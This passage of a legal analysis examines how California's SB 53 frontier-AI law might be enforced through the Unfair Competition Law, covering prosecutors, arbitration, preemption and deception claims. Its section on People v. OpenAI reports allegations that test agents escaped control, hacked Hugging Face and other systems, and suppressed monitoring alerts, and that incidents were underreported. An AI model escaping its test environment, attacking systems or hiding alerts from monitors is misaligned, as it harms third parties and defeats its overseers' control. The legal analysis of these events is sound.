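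The developer has a stronger argument against a district attorney than against a subscriber, though. A subscriber would seek a refund or a court order, neither of which closely resembles SB 53's penalty, but a district attorney would seek a civil penalty for the same breach, and the total could be far larger than SB 53 allows. The developer would argue that lawmakers can't have meant to stop district attorneys from seeking $1 million under SB 53 while leaving them free to seek $2.5 billion under the Unfair Competition Law.

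*Rose* is less useful to the district attorney too. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit against Bank of America partly because the UCL's remedies for private plaintiffs differed so much from the damages that Congress had repealed. A UCL penalty and an SB 53 penalty are the same kind of remedy, differing only in how much a court can award and who can seek it.

The best precedent for the district attorney is *Solus Industrial Innovations v. Superior Court* (2018). In 2009 a water heater exploded at a plastics factory in Orange County and killed two workers. The company had installed a residential model for industrial use. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace-safety agency, cited the company, and the county's district attorney later sued under the UCL, borrowing the state's workplace-safety standards.

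The district attorney asked for penalties of up to $2,500 per employee per day, over a period of almost 16 months. That comes to more than $1 million per employee, so a prosecutor can reach a large total without counting customers. The company argued that federal workplace-safety law preempted the claim. The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and let the district attorney seek the penalties.

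*Solus* shows that a local prosecutor can seek UCL penalties for breaches of safety rules that a state agency enforces with its own fines. But the dispute was about federal law, so the court did not have to decide whether a prosecutor can still do this when a California statute lets only one official recover its penalty. A developer could distinguish the case on that ground.

The better reading still favors the district attorney. California lawmakers can bar public officials from using the UCL's remedies, as they did expressly in the Item Pricing Act, but they put no such bar in SB 53.

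There may be about a two in five chance that a court would bar a district attorney from collecting UCL penalties for an SB 53 violation, somewhat higher than the chance that it would bar a private claim. A cautious district attorney could also seek an injunction and explain in the complaint why the court should allow it even if it rejects the penalties. The Attorney General does not face this risk, because SB 53 names that office as its enforcer.

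### How far a local case can reach

A developer releases the same model throughout California, so a local case would be worth much less if it could cover only one county. *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020) largely removed that concern.

The Orange County District Attorney had sued several drug companies under the UCL, accusing them of agreeing to keep a cheaper generic version of Niaspan, a cholesterol drug, off the market. The District Attorney sought penalties and restitution for sales across California. The companies argued that a county prosecutor could recover only for violations inside the county, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

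The California Supreme Court reversed. It found no geographic limit in the UCL's enforcement provisions and held that a district attorney may include violations from outside the county in a properly pleaded case. The companies had warned that an ambitious district attorney might settle claims that mattered to the whole state, but the court did not think this justified adding a limit to the statute.

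If 30,000 of the developer's million California subscribers live in one county, *Abbott* raises the theoretical maximum penalty in a suit by that county's district attorney from $75 million to $2.5 billion, counting one violation per subscriber. The decision was about district attorneys, but its reasoning probably extends to city attorneys, because the same provisions authorize them to sue and do not mention territory.

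*Abbott* does not resolve the question about the word "only" in SB 53, because the drug companies did not rely on a statute that reserved a penalty for the Attorney General. Still, a developer that asks a court to infer a limit on local prosecutors would be asking for an inference the Supreme Court declined to make in 2020.

The developer might worry more about several prosecutors reading the same framework differently. San Diego's City Attorney could decide that an ambiguous commitment required a test, while Alameda County's District Attorney decided that it did not. The Attorney General has some power to prevent this, because the California Constitution gives that office direct supervision of district attorneys. A company that settled with one prosecutor would want the settlement to cover the whole state, and would probably want the Attorney General to agree to it.

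### Why the preemption of local rules is a separate matter

A developer might argue that SB 53's preemption of local laws on catastrophic risk protects it from local prosecutors as well.

SB 53's preemption of local rules probably does not bar local prosecutors from suing under the UCL. A district attorney who brings such a suit is applying two state laws in a state court, and the county has not adopted any rule of its own. If San Francisco passed an ordinance requiring every frontier developer to run a particular cybersecurity test, SB 53 would preempt the ordinance, and the City Attorney could not base a UCL claim on it. If the City Attorney instead sued over a test that the developer's own framework required, the legal duty would come from section 22757.12, which is the same in every county.

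The developer could still cite the preemption clause as evidence that lawmakers wanted a single statewide policy. A local suit might undermine that uniformity, for example if a settlement required a test that SB 53 leaves to the developer's choice. But section 17205 requires an express limit, and an argument about lawmakers' general purpose does not meet that requirement. The clause shows that lawmakers considered cities and counties, and they restricted what those governments can adopt without restricting enforcement by their prosecutors.

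### The state's suit against OpenAI

The first major test of public enforcement is *People v. OpenAI*, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's view that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold at a legislative hearing on August 10, according to Mission Local. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena that followed sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

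The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm, as defendants. The California Department of Justice makes three main accusations in it.

The first is that OpenAI was careless. The state alleges that the company deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, then tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint describes other attacks, including intrusions into foreign government health databases and OpenAI's own systems.

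The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public. The company had assured them that it monitored its experiments closely and ran them in secure environments but, according to the complaint, it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Xinhua reported that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

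Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The state still has to prove these allegations. In its UCL claim, the allegations about OpenAI's assurances fit the fraudulent prong most easily.

For its public nuisance claim, the state would have to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with the community's rights. Its lawyers say they fear that rogue agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and banks (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI would probably answer that an attack on one company's servers did not interfere with a right shared by the whole public, and that a feared attack has not yet interfered with anything. The reports of similar intrusions help the state on both points.

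The four nonprofits that sued OpenAI and other developers four days earlier also rely on nuisance, but Bonta can bring the claim much more easily. The state does not need to show that it diverted staff from other projects, and the special-injury rule for private plaintiffs in nuisance suits does not apply to it.

### What the state wants from OpenAI

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, meaning remove the danger. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a $2,500 penalty for each UCL violation by each defendant. Barmann described the suit as seeking damages, but the complaint's caption lists civil penalties and equitable relief, not damages.

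If the judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. That is less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation, and a trivial amount for OpenAI. The state therefore has good reason to count each misleading statement, or each customer who received one, as a violation, since either count could be much higher.

The court orders could matter more than the money. In the case of the skipped test, a judge could order little more than what the framework required. A nuisance claim does not depend on the framework, so the judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test systems or monitor them in a particular way, even if OpenAI had never promised to. Abatement can also be expensive. In 2017, in a nuisance case brought by a group of California cities and counties, the Court of Appeal upheld an order making three companies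 pay to remove lead paint hazards from homes, although it limited the order to older houses.

OpenAI has not accepted the state's account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office.

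Other labs have the same problem, which is not much of a defense to either claim but might persuade a judge that OpenAI's practices were normal for the industry. OpenAI could more usefully oppose an injunction by arguing, as U-Haul did, that it has already stopped the conduct. In August it said it was creating more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. The state would answer that OpenAI is still testing powerful models and could relax these measures at any time.

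Bonta defended the lawsuit in a November 22 newsletter, accusing OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after service to respond to a complaint, so OpenAI's answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

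### What the choice of claims shows

The complaint's caption cites the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials abate a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, so the state does not appear to seek SB 53's penalty.

That does not settle whether the state is borrowing SB 53. Lawyers usually identify borrowed statutes in the detailed UCL claim, and a caption can cite section 17200 alone even if the claim relies on other laws. The complaint's opening allegations do not mention SB 53, and neither do the accounts of the suit by Xinhua, Barmann or CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Citing the case as an example of borrowing SB 53 would be a mistake unless the UCL claim names the act.

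The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies comes closest to a framework breach. But the state uses it in the complaint's introduction to explain why OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. To bring a borrowed claim, the state would have to identify a commitment in the framework OpenAI published under SB 53 and show that the company broke it. An internal policy on test environments might not be part of that document.

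Bonta had good reasons to prefer the UCL and nuisance law even if OpenAI also violated SB 53. The state can get only a penalty under section 22757.15, but it can get court orders under the UCL and nuisance law. SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that. SB 53 also has a good-faith exception for false statements, whereas the UCL's fraudulent prong does not require the state to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive.

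The choice is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI complied with its framework. Snow's testimony is also weak evidence of that, since it concerned the duty to report incidents. Bonta could ask to add an SB 53 claim later if he finds a clear breach in OpenAI's records.

Private plaintiffs would learn little about the word "only" even from an amended complaint that borrowed SB 53, because OpenAI would have no reason to argue that the wrong person had sued. They would learn much more from a suit by a district attorney or San Francisco's City Attorney. Like a subscriber, neither official can seek SB 53's penalty, so the judge would have to decide whether that official can use the UCL instead.

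## What else could stop or narrow a private suit?

An AI developer would probably answer a subscriber's suit by citing its terms of use, which subscribers, unlike prosecutors, have agreed to. It could also try to move a private case to federal court, ask the judge to leave the dispute to regulators, or argue that SB 53 is invalid.

### Arbitration and class waivers

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge, and the loser usually cannot appeal. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) ban class actions and require individual users to arbitrate any claim "arising out of or relating to" the terms or the company's services. A user must first give OpenAI 60 days to settle the dispute informally, and then a single arbitrator hears the claim, by video if possible.

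The ban on class claims would hurt the subscriber in the hypothetical more than having to arbitrate would, because few people will arbitrate alone over a $6 overpayment.

Lawyers sometimes get around class-action bans by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, so that the company owes thousands of fees. OpenAI's terms weaken this tactic. If the same lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one hearing and one set of fees. If 10,000 subscribers filed claims this way, OpenAI would face about 200 sets of fees.

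A subscriber can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, though most people probably don't. It is unclear whether opting out also lifts the separate ban on class actions. If it doesn't, the subscriber could cite a 2005 decision in which the California Supreme Court refused to enforce class-action bans that let companies keep small sums wrongly taken from many customers. In 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped courts from applying that rule to arbitration agreements, but a subscriber who has opted out is no longer bound by one.

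The terms also cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater. The cap would not affect a subscriber who has paid $200 and wants at most $60 back.

Other developers' terms differ. One entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes Anthropic's terms as requiring disputes to be heard only in San Francisco courts, but another quotes an arbitration agreement and class waiver from the terms for Claude.ai. The entries may describe different versions. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), anyone who keeps using Claude after a change accepts the new terms, so a subscriber would have to check which version applied. The proposed class action over Claude's usage limits has reached a federal magistrate judge, which suggests at least some subscribers can sue in court.

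A company also has to show that users had fair notice of its terms. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, a federal judge in California refused to move a proposed class action to Texas because the sign-up and chat screens for xAI's chatbot, Grok, did not make the terms conspicuous enough. The dispute was about a clause on where users could sue, but the same lack of notice could defeat an arbitration clause.

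### Injunctions that protect the public

Arbitration clauses are less effective against a request for an injunction. Sharon McGill sued Citibank over how it marketed and ran a plan she had paid for, which was meant to protect credit card customers who lost their jobs or became disabled. The bank's arbitration clause ruled out injunctions for the public's benefit, both in court and in arbitration.

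In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court unanimously refused to enforce that restriction. It relied on a Civil Code section that bars private agreements from overriding a law established for a public reason. The court also held that a plaintiff who has lost money can seek such an injunction without bringing a class action. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that federal arbitration law does not preempt the rule.

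The rule protects only injunctions whose main purpose is to prevent future harm to the general public. In *Hodges v. Comcast* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an order changing how a cable company handled subscribers' data did not qualify, because it would benefit only subscribers. Some California appellate decisions have read the rule more broadly. An order to run a cybersecurity test should qualify under either reading, since an untested model can attack people who have never used it.

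OpenAI appears to have written its terms with *McGill* in mind. They let a court decide requests for public injunctions, but only after an arbitrator has decided all other issues, including the underlying claim. A subscriber who gave up the refund and asked only for an injunction might still have to arbitrate whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI could have replaced the model by the time the case reached a judge. If the arbitrator had found no violation, OpenAI would also argue that the finding settled the court case.

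### Plaintiffs who never signed anything

The watchdog, the rival and the hacked company need to rely on *McGill* only if they have agreed to the developer's terms. An attack by an AI agent does not by itself create a contract between the company attacked and the agent's developer.

Many companies buy AI services, though. OpenAI has separate terms for business customers and consumers, so a hacked company that is a customer would need to read its own contract before suing. Even if that contract requires arbitration, the company could argue that the attack had nothing to do with the service it bought. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Revitch v. DirecTV* (2020). A man had signed a wireless contract with AT&T, which later acquired the satellite television company DirecTV. The court held that the contract's arbitration clause did not cover his complaint about DirecTV's automated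 calls.

Watchdog staff probably use chatbots too, and may need accounts to test them. An employee's personal account should not bind the group to the developer's terms of use, but an account in the group's name might let the developer argue that the group is bound.

### Moving the case to federal court

SB 53 and the UCL are state laws, so a private suit would normally start in a California court. A defendant can move ("remove") some cases to federal court, but not merely because it plans to raise a constitutional defense.

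Removal to federal court is possible if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but a defendant generally cannot remove a case on this ground if it was sued in its home state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so a watchdog's suit against any of them there would probably stay in state court. The four nonprofits also sued SpaceX, which is based in Texas, but that case should stay in state court in San Francisco too because SpaceX's co-defendants are from California.

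Class actions are easier to remove to federal court. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, a defendant can generally remove a case with at least 100 class members and more than $5 million at stake if any class member comes from a different state than any defendant. A class of 1 million subscribers who each overpaid by $6 would qualify. The plaintiffs' lawyers could keep a case against a California developer in state court by limiting the class to Californians. But if Californians were an eighth of the subscribers, the overpayments at stake would fall from $6 million to $750,000.

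Federal courts also apply their own standing rules under Article III of the U.S. Constitution. A subscriber who overpaid has standing to seek a refund, but needs to face a real threat of future harm to seek an injunction. In *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), the Ninth Circuit allowed a buyer who felt misled by the label on "flushable" wipes to seek an injunction because she could not trust the label in the future. A subscriber who wants to keep using the chatbot could make the same argument about the developer's safety promises.

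The watchdog would struggle in federal court because of the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 decision on organizational standing. But if the developer removed the case to federal court and the judge found no standing, the judge would have to send it back to state court, where *Aetna* applies. The developer would also have the burden of establishing federal jurisdiction, so it would have to argue that the watchdog had been injured.

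### Restitution when damages would do

Even a subscriber with federal standing may be unable to get restitution in federal court. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), the Ninth Circuit ruled that federal courts cannot award restitution under the UCL unless the plaintiff lacks an adequate legal remedy, such as damages. Kathleen Sonner had brought a class action over Joint Juice, a drink marketed as good for the joints. Shortly before trial, she dropped her damages claim so that a judge would decide the case instead of a jury, and asked for $32 million in restitution. The restitution claim failed because she had earlier sought the same amount in damages.

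The court's later rulings have made this defense less final:

- In *Guzman v. Polaris Industries* (2022), it held that a damages claim can count as an adequate remedy even if the plaintiff waited too long to bring it. But it told the trial judge to dismiss the UCL claim in a way that let the plaintiff try again in state court.
- Sonner did try again in state court, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to block the new suit.
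- In *Ruiz v. Bradford Exchange* (2025), it held that a judge can send a removed case back to state court on this ground, but must first give the defendant a chance to waive the objection and stay in federal court.

A developer that removes a class action therefore risks having it sent back to state court if it relies on *Sonner*. If it waives that objection, the federal judge can consider restitution.

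*Sonner* also affects what the subscriber should plead. A subscriber who relied on a false safety promise may be able to seek damages under another consumer law, and the developer would argue that those damages are an adequate remedy. A claim based only on the duty to comply with the framework gives the subscriber no obvious way to seek damages, because SB 53 doesn't provide them to customers. Pleading reliance therefore makes UCL standing easier to establish but restitution harder to get in federal court.

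The defense is weaker against a request for an injunction, because a payment for past harm does not require a developer to test its next model.

### Asking the court to stay out

Judges have discretion over the UCL's remedies and sometimes decline to grant them in disputes better suited to lawmakers or regulators. The leading example is *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001). PacifiCare, a health insurer, paid a doctors' group a fixed amount per patient to arrange care. The group went bankrupt without paying a hospital's bills, and the hospital sued PacifiCare under the UCL. The Court of Appeal declined to intervene because it would have had to decide how insurers should pay for care and how they should supervise the groups they paid, which it considered questions of economic policy.

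In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), the Court of Appeal declined to enforce a minimum staffing rule for nursing homes, partly because the judge would have had to calculate nursing hours at many facilities and keep monitoring them. A developer would argue that AI safety is at least as complicated. To decide whether a model's remaining risk was "acceptable", a judge might have to assess tests of whether the model can help design viruses, and choose between experts who disagree about how dangerous it is. An injunction might also require the judge to supervise releases for years.

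The plaintiff would reply that the legislature already made the policy choice when it required developers to comply with their frameworks. Courts routinely decide whether a company broke a legal duty. The Court of Appeal took that view in *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), where a family accused an insurer of refusing to cover therapies for autism. The court let the UCL claim proceed because the judge could interpret the insurance contract and the mental-health law without deciding what treatment each child needed.

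Whether a court should stay out of an SB 53 case therefore depends on the commitment at issue. A judge can easily determine whether a developer ran a named test before release, but would have much more trouble reviewing a "holistic judgment" about risk. This defense is stronger against the nonprofits suing five AI companies than against a plaintiff who borrows SB 53, because the nonprofits want a judge to halt the development of new models, a policy no legislature has adopted.

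A related doctrine, primary jurisdiction, lets a judge pause a case while an agency decides a question within its expertise. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Farmers Insurance Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), after the Attorney General accused insurers of denying good drivers a discount required by law. The court paused the UCL claim so the Insurance Commissioner could consider the dispute first.

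SB 53 has no equivalent of the Insurance Commissioner, so a judge who paused a case about a framework breach would have no agency decision to wait for. The argument for a pause is better in a case about late incident reports, because the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews them.

OpenAI could still ask the court to pause a private suit because of the Attorney General's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A private plaintiff might rely on the same evidence, and two judges could issue conflicting orders about the same safeguards. But both cases could go to one judge in San Francisco, and a suit over a skipped test on another model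 would overlap much less. Even if the court granted a pause, it would only delay the private claim.

### Free speech and SB 53

A developer could argue that SB 53 is unconstitutional. If a court strikes down the duty to comply with a framework, the Unfair Competition Law claim based on that duty also fails.

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 this way, but xAI has challenged a related California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI sued under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' organization. It argues that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

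On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, PPC Land (2026) reported. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq cautioned that the ruling showed only that xAI had not met the demanding test for early relief, not that the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California argued that the law serves "an important governmental interest", as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In July, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supported the state on the ground that transparency helps people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet, so Bernal's decision is the latest.

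Lawfare expects the appeal to influence how courts evaluate other AI transparency laws, because the outcome may depend on how strictly judges must review them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes a company disclose uncontroversial facts about its product, but much stricter when the state makes it express opinions on contested subjects. In 2024, for example, the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

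SB 53 requires developers to disclose facts, such as a model's release date, and assessments that are closer to opinions, such as whether the model could cause a catastrophe. A developer could challenge the required assessments by citing another 2024 decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that made online businesses assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The state would answer that testing whether a model can break into a power grid does not involve judging which speech is harmful.

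The duty to comply with a published framework is the most useful to a plaintiff and the easiest to defend against a First Amendment challenge. Running a promised test or securing a model's weights is conduct, not speech, and a company has no First Amendment right to skip it. A developer would have to argue that the duty to comply depends on the duty to write and publish a framework, so a court that strikes down the second must also strike down the first. A trade-secret challenge would be weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013, because SB 53 expressly allows developers to redact trade secrets.

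### Federal preemption

Congress could end borrowed claims more easily than the courts. A valid federal statute can override state law, but Congress had not passed one that displaced state AI laws by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal government has tried other methods:

- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.
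- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement describing laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.
- The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's act, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled.

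A developer could repeat these arguments in a UCL case, but for now it cannot cite a federal statute that clearly displaces SB 53.

The bills in Congress are a bigger threat. In June 2026, two House members released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A plaintiff might argue that this ban doesn't cover a UCL suit because, under *Rose*, such a suit does not "enforce" the borrowed statute. That argument would probably fail, because *Rose* interpreted California law and courts often treat private suits as a way for states to impose their own rules.

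A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including risk transparency and incident reporting. Those two are SB 53's main subjects, although a plaintiff could argue that a law in force since January 2026 is not "new". The bill would preserve generally applicable laws such as the UCL, but that would not help a plaintiff who needed SB 53 to make the conduct unlawful.

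One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since proposed what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so this version may have a better chance there than a complete ban. If it became law, a court would have to decide whether SB 53 was stronger than the federal law, perhaps one duty at a time.

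Preemption might not end every borrowed claim. If Congress created its own duty to follow a safety framework, plaintiffs could try to borrow the federal statute, as the bank customers did in *Rose*. That would work only if Congress left room for state remedies, and developers would presumably lobby against its doing so.

### Which defenses would stop the most plaintiffs

The table ranks the defenses by how many of the four hypothetical plaintiffs each would stop if it succeeded.

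| Defense | Who would be stopped | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption or a successful constitutional challenge to the duty to comply | All four | Weak under current law, but Congress could change that |
| Judicial abstention | Up to all four, if they rely on a vague commitment | Weak against a promise to run a specific test |
| Arbitration and class waiver | The subscriber, and possibly a hacked company that is also a customer | Strong against an OpenAI subscriber who has not opted out |
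| *Sonner* | The subscriber's restitution claim, in federal court only | Fair if the subscriber could seek damages, but the claim can usually return to state court |
| Lack of federal standing | Nobody permanently, if the case began in state court | Strong against the watchdog, but only sends the case back |
| Primary jurisdiction | Nobody permanently | Weak, because no agency decides whether a developer followed its framework |

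Defenses that would stop every private plaintiff are currently unlikely to succeed, but arbitration is likely to work against the only plaintiff with a realistic claim to restitution. A developer with OpenAI's terms therefore has more reason to fear an injunction sought by someone who never signed up than a large refund case.

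## Could the same conduct be challenged under the UCL without relying on SB 53?

A plaintiff may need a UCL claim that does not depend on SB 53, because a court could find that the act bars UCL claims based on violations of it, or Congress could preempt the act. The fraudulent and unfair prongs do not require a violation of another law, and the unlawful prong can borrow other laws, such as California's public nuisance law. The state's suit against OpenAI and the nonprofits' suit against five AI companies both appear to make claims of this kind.

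Borrowing SB 53 still adds liability for the breach itself. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical skips its cybersecurity test, admits this in the model's system card, and releases a model that never attacks anyone. The developer has deceived and harmed nobody, but it has violated section 22757.12. Without that section, a plaintiff would have to show that the conduct was misleading, unfair or a nuisance.

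### Misleading customers about safety

Under the fraudulent prong, a plaintiff must show that the developer's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the developer meant to deceive anyone. A private plaintiff must also have relied on the statements and lost money.

A published safety commitment can be such a statement whether or not SB 53 requires the developer to publish it. But breaking a promise does not automatically make it misleading. If the developer intended to test every model when the subscriber signed up, the promise became misleading only when the developer released the untested model and left the promise on its website. The subscriber could then probably complain only about payments made after that.

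The statement must also be specific, because courts dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning vague boasts that no reasonable customer would take as fact. In a 1997 grass seed case decided under federal advertising law, the Ninth Circuit treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but not "50% Less Mowing", which was specific and measurable. An AI developer's statement that "we test every model for cyberattack ability before release" is similarly specific, while "we take safety seriously" is closer to the "Less is More" slogan.

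Statements of opinion are also hard to challenge. If a developer writes that it believes a model's remaining risk is acceptable, a plaintiff would probably have to show that the developer did not believe this or had no reasonable basis for it.

### A promise that customers could measure

The proposed class action over Claude's usage limits concerns a specific promise about Anthropic's two Max plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month. Anthropic advertised them as giving "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", which cost $17 to $20 a month. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, but users also had weekly limits. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 plan allowed 3.5 times as much weekly use as Pro and the $200 plan six times as much.

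On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Anthropic's motion to dismiss *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*. Tse asked whether the advertising could mislead a significant portion of customers acting reasonably. Because customers pay by the month, they could plausibly expect five or 20 times more usage per month. Anthropic explained that the figures applied per session, but the explanation was two links away from its main sales pages, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026). Tse also noted that judges rarely dismiss such claims at this stage, because deceptiveness is usually a question of fact.

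A developer could make the same mistake with safety. Suppose its sales page says it tests every model for dangerous capabilities, but the limit to tests it considers practicable appears only in an appendix to its framework. A court could find the sales page misleading even though the appendix is accurate.

Tse, however, analyzed the advertising under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a separate law against deceiving consumers, and according to Constantin dismissed the UCL and false-advertising claims. Claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract survived, as did one plaintiff's claim under the consumer act. *Sonner* may explain the dismissals, since the surviving claims could give customers damages, making restitution unnecessary in federal court. The finding on deception is still useful to a UCL plaintiff because courts apply the same reasonable-consumer test under both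 laws.

The plaintiffs had until December 2 to amend the dismissed claims, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). If they did not, Anthropic must answer the existing complaint by December 16.

The fraudulent prong can also apply to promises that a company made before SB 53 took effect. For example, xAI's 2025 rule on how often its models could lie on the MASK benchmark is as easy to check as a usage limit. A customer who paid for Grok Code Fast 1 because of that rule could allege deception, although such a customer might be hard to find.

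### Silence about a skipped test

A plaintiff has a harder case if the developer never promised to run a test and simply didn't mention that it hadn't. The leading example of a claim based on silence is *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc.* (2018). Robert Hodsdon complained that Mars's chocolate labels did not disclose that child or slave labor in the Ivory Coast might have produced some of the cocoa. He said he would have paid less for the chocolate, or not bought it, if he had known.

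The Ninth Circuit ruled for Mars under all three UCL prongs. Judge Tashima explained that a company is liable for an omission only if it contradicts something the company said or concerns a fact the company had a duty to disclose. The California cases that Hodsdon cited had recognized such a duty for physical defects that affect a product's central function, such as a laptop screen that goes dark, but forced labor does not affect how chocolate functions. The following month, the Ninth Circuit (2018) applied the same reasoning to shrimp from Costco.

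A developer would argue that a skipped test is like forced labor in a supply chain, because it concerns how the company made the chatbot and doesn't affect how well it works. The plaintiff could answer that the untested model is dangerous. Tashima left open whether a seller must disclose a safety hazard that does not affect the product's central function. But the plaintiff would then need evidence of an actual hazard, not just a missing test.

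The plaintiff would do better to identify something the developer did say. Tashima distinguished a case where the car dealer CarMax made statements about a car's brakes and lights without mentioning a safety recall that affected them. A developer that promises to test every model, then releases one without mentioning that it skipped the test, has told a similar half-truth. SB 53's transparency reports could also create a duty to disclose, but then the plaintiff would be relying on SB 53 again.

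### What counts as unfair

The unfair prong does not require deception, but courts disagree about the test for unfairness. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court rejected earlier definitions as "too amorphous" because businesses could not tell from them what they were allowed to do. For suits between competitors, it required a finding of unfairness to be "tethered to some legislatively declared policy" or to an actual or threatened effect on competition.

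The test the court then adopted is narrower than that phrase suggests. The conduct must threaten to violate an antitrust law, violate the policy or spirit of one, or otherwise significantly threaten or harm competition. SB 53 is not an antitrust law, so the rival developer in the hypothetical would have trouble using it under this test. The court also distinguished harm to a competitor from harm to competition, and the rival's lost $5 million contract shows only harm to a competitor. The rival would do better to borrow SB 53 under the unlawful prong.

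*Cel-Tech* did not decide what is unfair to consumers, and the question is still unsettled. The UCL Practitioner's *Three-way split on "unfair" conduct* (2020) identifies three tests that lower courts have used:

- **Balancing:** The court weighs the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the conduct. It may also ask whether the conduct is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers.
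- **Tethering:** The plaintiff must connect the unfairness to a policy in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation.
- **Section 5:** The plaintiff must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The name comes from the federal law that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

The choice of unfairness test can decide a case. In 2006, one Court of Appeal rejected the tethering test in consumer cases, partly because that test did not fit the broad scope of section 17200, according to The UCL Practitioner's *New UCL "unfair" prong decision* (2006).

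The hacked company would have a strong argument under the Section 5 test. It lost $400,000, it could not avoid an attack by a model it had never used, and the developer gained little from skipping the testing except an earlier release. The company would still have to prove that the skipped testing led to the attack, and persuade the judge to apply a consumer test to a business that bought nothing. The subscriber's $6 overpayment is a weaker injury, although a judge might consider the total across a million subscribers.

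### SB 53 as a source of policy

Under the tethering test, a plaintiff could cite SB 53 as evidence of legislative policy instead of basing the claim on a violation of it. Conduct can offend a statute's policy without breaking the statute, so this approach might reach some conduct that SB 53 does not cover. Examples include a developer with $450 million in revenue that publishes a safety framework and ignores it, or a large developer that breaks a voluntary policy outside its statutory framework.

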